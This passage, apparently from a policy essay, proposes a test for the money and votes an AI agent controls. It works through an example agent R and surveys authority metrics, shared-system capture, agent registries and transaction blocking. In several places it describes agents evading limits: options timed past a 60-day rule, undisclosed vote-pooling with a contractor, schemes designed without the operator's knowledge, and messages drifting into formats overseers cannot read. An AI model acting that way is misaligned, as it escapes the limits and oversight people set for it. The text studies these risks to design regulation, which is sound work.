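2. *Rights to acquire.* Property also counts if the agent, or its operator on its behalf, has a right to acquire it, even if the right begins later. Securities law ignores rights that begin more than 60 days ahead, but an agent could easily choose options that begin on day 61.
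3. *Aggregation.* The votes of everyone who votes as the agent directs, or has agreed to vote with it, count together.
4. *Look-through.* If those votes reach 50 percent of a company, all the company's assets count, and the same rule applies to any company whose shares it holds. Below 50 percent, only the value of the shares counts.
5. *Presumptions.* A holder presumably follows the agent if the agent or its operator paid for the holding, or if the holder shares a bank account or private key with the agent. An agent that directs 25 percent of a company's votes and also runs its purchasing or accounts presumably controls it. The operator can present evidence against either presumption.
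6. *Schemes to evade.* Property counts anyway if the agent or its operator arranged a holding in order to keep it out of the total.

The last rule differs from its model in securities law, which applies to a person's plan or scheme. An agent might design the arrangement without telling anyone, so under the draft test the agent's own messages also count as evidence of the purpose.

### What agent R controls

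R has a limit of $100,000. Its own account holds $60,000, and a sub-agent that follows R's instructions has another account with $30,000. The investment account of R's operator holds 40 percent of company L at R's direction. A contractor owns another 15 percent of L and votes as R asks. L has $200,000 in cash and owns half of company M, which has $80,000. Neither company has debts, and every share carries one vote.

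| What the method counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The account in R's name | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| All accounts R directs | $60,000 + $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Those accounts, plus the operator's proportional stake in L and M | $90,000 + 40% × ($200,000 + 50% × $80,000) | $186,000 |
| Those accounts, plus all the money of companies R controls | $90,000 + $200,000 + $80,000 | $370,000 |

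R is within its limit by the first two methods. The third method is to count R's share of what L owns. L's cash and its half of M are together worth $240,000, and R's 40 percent of that is $96,000. The contractor's 15 percent adds nothing here because the contractor keeps the dividends.

The fourth method adds the contractor's votes to the operator's. With 55 percent of the votes, R can choose L's board, so all of L's $200,000 counts. L's half of M meets the 50 percent threshold exactly, so M's $80,000 counts too. The value of L's shares in M does not count separately, since M's money is already in the total. The draft test uses this method, which puts R $270,000 over its limit.

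A creditor who wants to seize R's account needs the first total. The operator also legally owns the shares in L, so an ownership test applied to the operator would give a higher total. The $90,000 matters most to a bank that sets payment limits, because it is roughly what a fault or a stolen password could cost within minutes. An insurer would look at the $186,000, because it reflects what the operator's side stands to gain or lose.

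The $370,000 measures R's power to direct money. R could not just take that money, because other people own 45 percent of L and L's directors owe them duties, but R could decide whom L hires and which suppliers it pays. If L had borrowed $100,000 of the cash it holds, the proportional total would fall to $146,000, but the control total would stay at $370,000, because R can direct borrowed money too.

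### How small changes move the total

If the threshold were *more than* 50 percent, only L's half of M would count. It would add $40,000 instead of $80,000, and R's total would be $330,000. Whether that total is more accurate depends on who owns the other half of M.

The contractor's stake has a much larger effect. Suppose the contractor sells 6 percent of L to an independent buyer, which leaves R with 49 percent of the votes. Only the value of those shares now counts, so R's total drops from $370,000 to $207,600. Yet R may have lost very little influence, especially if many small holders own the rest of L. Under the presumption in rule 5, if R also ran L's purchasing, L and M would still count in full unless the operator could show that R did not control L.

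An option can replace the contractor. If L has 1,000 shares and the operator owns 400, an option to buy 100 existing shares brings R to 50 percent. If the shares would be newly issued, the option has to cover 200, because issuing them also increases the company's total.

The result also depends on whether the operator follows R's directions. If the operator studied each of R's proposals and often voted the other way, the 40 percent would not count as R's. R would then direct only the two accounts and the contractor's $36,000 of shares, a total of $126,000. An official could compare the operator's votes with R's recommendations, but constant agreement would not prove control, as in the Esteem case.

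### Influence that has no total

A company's votes add up to 100 percent, so if R directs 55 percent, everyone else has 45. Many other kinds of influence have no fixed total. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that control is not always zero-sum, meaning one party can gain it without another losing it. Several parties can also lose control at once. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 percent of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025, so a failure at one of them could affect many firms.

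In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured what the participants in three coding agents, both software and human users, could do. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out which groups of participants could bring about each one. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its authority is the average of these scores.

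In one setting of Codex, a coding agent, the main assistant could achieve 318 of 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Outcomes that need approval count half, so its authority was (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. If the assistant starts a second one with the same permissions, both score 0.764, whereas two shareholders could not each have 76.4 percent of a company's votes.

Lawmakers could list the most dangerous outcomes and require a second participant for each, for example by forbidding any agent to change a payroll system alone. A percentage cap would make little sense for this kind of authority. Chen and colleagues found that switching Codex to "Full Access" barely increased the number of outcomes the whole system could achieve, from 597 to 599, but raised the share that the assistant could achieve alone from 53 to 100 percent. A rule about required approvals would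 catch that increase in what the assistant can do alone, which a list of the whole system's capabilities would miss. The second participant would also have to be independent, since a reviewer running on the same model might overlook the same mistakes.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a method closer to look-through. It links two agents if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Each link gets a score, which is higher if the agents' permissions span distant parts of an organisation or involve sensitive data. An agent's reach then includes the actions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others, along links that score at or above a chosen threshold.

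Suppose R writes orders to a file that an accounting agent reads. If the accounting agent can also read payroll records in a different department, Parisel's formula gives the link a score between 0.5 and 1, depending on how sensitive the records are. If everything R can write and the accounting agent can read belongs to one department, the score is at most 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 would count the first link and ignore the second, but someone has to choose that threshold. Parisel describes the score as a measure of exposure, not proof that one agent commands another, so it would better justify inspecting an agent than penalising its operator.

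The influence of advice is even harder to measure. Suppose a bank's staff follow R's recommendation on 95 of 100 loans. If they would have made the same decision without R on 90 of those 95, R changed only five. An investigator could estimate this number by withholding R's advice on a random sample of loans and comparing the decisions. But even a good estimate could not be treated as R's share of control over the loans, because a second adviser might change the same decisions. The estimate would also miss an agent that gave honest advice on 1,000 loans and misleading advice on the one that mattered to its goal.

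### Influence over shared systems

Some shared systems do keep records that a limit could use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, describes the risk of "substrate capture". A few agents gain disproportionate influence over something that many agents rely on, such as a marketplace or a directory of tools, which helps them gain more. For example, an agent with a good reputation score attracts more customers, whose reviews then improve its score.

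Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed this at scale, but agents have begun to build parts of their own environment. In AI Village, an experiment that has run for over a year, agents created a public page where outside agents could contact them and listed themselves in directories for agents. Reid and colleagues also cite UK AI Security Institute research on tools that agents can connect to, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later.

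Suggested remedies include ceilings, taxes and reallocation. These are much easier to apply to resources that the system itself records, such as reputation scores, than to prices. A directory could, for instance, limit each operator's agents to a combined 5 percent of its listings, but it would have to know which agents share an operator. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

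### Agents that manage other people's money

The draft test would also catch agents that are doing what people hired them to do. Suppose an agent invests for 500 clients with $40,000 each. It directs $20 million, which is 200 times R's limit. The test correctly classifies the agent as controlling the money, but the clients chose this arrangement and may be able to end it whenever they like.

Raising every agent's limit to $20 million would make the limit useless for agents like R. A separate, higher limit for managed money would work better, if a custodian holds the assets, the agent can trade but cannot pay anyone else, and every client can withdraw immediately. The agent's votes should still count under the ordinary rules, as a pension fund manager's do in securities law.

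Presumptions can cause a different mistake, by treating independent people as one. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402, a system that lets software pay for data and other online services with digital dollars. They examined 136.7 million payments made on the Base blockchain over 280 days, which totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. They traced who had funded the accounts and where the money went.

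| What the records showed | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious, because the money went back to the same account or circulated in a closed group | 21.20% |
| Internal to a group of linked accounts | 63.78% |
| Not attributable to any such group | 15.02% |

These figures suggest that most of the apparent trade between agents was not independent, but they do not show that one person controlled each group. Companies that provide wallets for agents often fund many customers' accounts from one treasury, which looks the same on the blockchain as one person funding many fake customers. Ling and colleagues therefore never treat common funding alone as proof of single control.

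The first presumption in rule 5 would lead to that mistake if nobody could challenge it. A wallet company that put $50 into each of 10,000 customers' accounts would appear to direct $500,000. It could rebut the presumption by showing that each customer chose what their own agent bought. R's operator could not rebut it that way for the contractor, because the contractor votes as R requests.

### Who would supply the data

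To calculate R's $370,000, an official would need R's messages, the bank and brokerage records, the shareholder lists of L and M, and the contractor's agreement. No single party has all of these. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. R's bank would likewise see a payment to the contractor but not the promise to vote.

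Gong lists what market participants need to know when an agent acts, including who authorised the action, what limits applied and whether the other side delivered. Payment companies have started to supply the simplest part of this information. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and both banks see that an agent made a purchase. Gordon (2026) writes in *‘Know your agent’* that banks and card networks are racing to verify who or what is spending money.

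Public standards are less advanced. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. The choice affects a control test because an official cannot add up an agent's holdings over a year if its identity changes every day. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a follow-up project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegation, which in R's case runs from the operator through R to the sub-agent and the contractor.

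Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for the identity, delegated authority and accountability of AI agents in finance (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Its main concern is agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). A control test would matter most for these agents.

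A register that anyone can join would not be enough. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, an open system for registering agents on blockchains. More than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by May 13, 2026. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file and a live service. On Ethereum, 1 percent of the accounts owned 58.5 percent of the agents.

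The system also publishes reviews of agents. Between 59 and 91 percent of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like fake identities in groups under common control. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. The system forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner who can open another account can get around this rule.

### Are agents easier to observe than people?

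Two people can agree over dinner that one will hold shares for the other, and leave no record. To make a similar arrangement, an AI agent normally has to send a message or make a payment, and software can record both automatically. An official with all of R's messages might confirm in an afternoon that R had an arrangement with the contractor, whereas American regulators took almost nine years to discover BCCI's arrangement with its nominees.

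But the operator usually keeps the messages and can withhold or delete them. Some operators may not know that the messages exist. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An honest firm could therefore submit an incomplete list.

The messages may also become harder to read. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could drift from ordinary language toward shorter formats that people need special tools to interpret. An operator could require a plain-language explanation with every message, but the explanation might not match the agent's reasoning.

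Operators cannot delete public payment records, so these remain available when logs are missing. Ling and colleagues could count every x402 payment on Base, but the blockchain did not identify who controlled any of them. Agents are therefore easier to observe than human owners when the agents' operators cooperate, but this advantage shrinks quickly when an operator wants to hide something.

### Reporting and blocking

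The mildest consequence is a duty to report. R's operator might have to report all four totals once the largest passed $80,000, which software could do every day. Reporting would suit wallet companies and fund managers, whose totals may be high for innocent reasons. It would also suit influence over shared systems, where nobody yet knows what limit would be reasonable. But a report does not stop an agent from acquiring more, and a dishonest operator may not file one.

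Blocking stops a transaction before it happens. In the public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose, a transaction outside an agent's recorded permissions would fail, much as a card payment above the cardholder's limit does.

Checking each transaction separately can still miss an excessive total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a series of valid payments can together exceed the intended limit, especially if several agents share the work. Twenty payments of $9,000 would each fall under a $10,000 limit per transaction but move $180,000 in total.

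*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, deals with this by subtracting everything a sub-agent spends from its parent's budget as well. If R had a budget of $90,000 and gave a sub-agent $30,000 of it, the two could spend at most $90,000 between them. A sub-agent could start others, up to five levels deep, but a human would have to approve each new one.

Computer failures can cause overspending even with a shared budget. Suppose R has $5,000 left and orders $4,000 of stock, but the supplier's reply gets lost. If the system assumes that the order failed and lets R try again, R may spend $8,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that reserves the money before the order goes out. The $4,000 would stay reserved until the system knew what had happened, so R could not spend it twice. The method kept total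 spending within the budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and network failures.

All these methods limit spending, so none would detect the contractor's promise to vote with R. A broker could block a purchase that took R to 50 percent of L only if it knew about the contractor's 15 percent. If an official discovered the promise later, they could neutralise R's votes by having them cast in the same proportions as everyone else's, as Virgin America's voting trust did in a conflict of interest. This would be milder than forcing a sale.

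### Forced disposal

Selling the shares would not bring R within its limit if R kept control of the proceeds. If the operator sold its 40 percent of L for $96,000 and paid the money into R's account, R would direct $186,000 in cash and still have the contractor's votes.

Taking away R's authority works better. If the operator itself decides how to vote its shares in L and the contractor stops following R, R is left with its two accounts and $90,000. Human owners usually lose property when they are ordered to dispose of it, but an AI agent's operator can keep the property and change who makes the decisions. A mistaken order to remove R's authority would therefore do less damage than a mistaken order to sell. A forced sale at a 20 percent discount would cost the operator $19,200, which it could not recover by winning an appeal and buying the shares back at full price.

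Officials could use the three consequences in stages. The operator would report at $80,000, and banks and brokers would block new acquisitions at $100,000. An order to withdraw R's authority would normally require a hearing first, since it might rest on disputed evidence about the contractor. If R crossed the limit without acting, for example because M's cash balance rose after it won a large contract, the operator would need some time to comply.

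Withdrawal also has to reach everyone who deals with the agent. Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider there is no reliable way to announce that a digital credential is no longer valid. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. A credential also matters only to people who check it. The contractor follows R's messages without asking for one, and could keep doing so after the order unless the operator stopped R from sending them.
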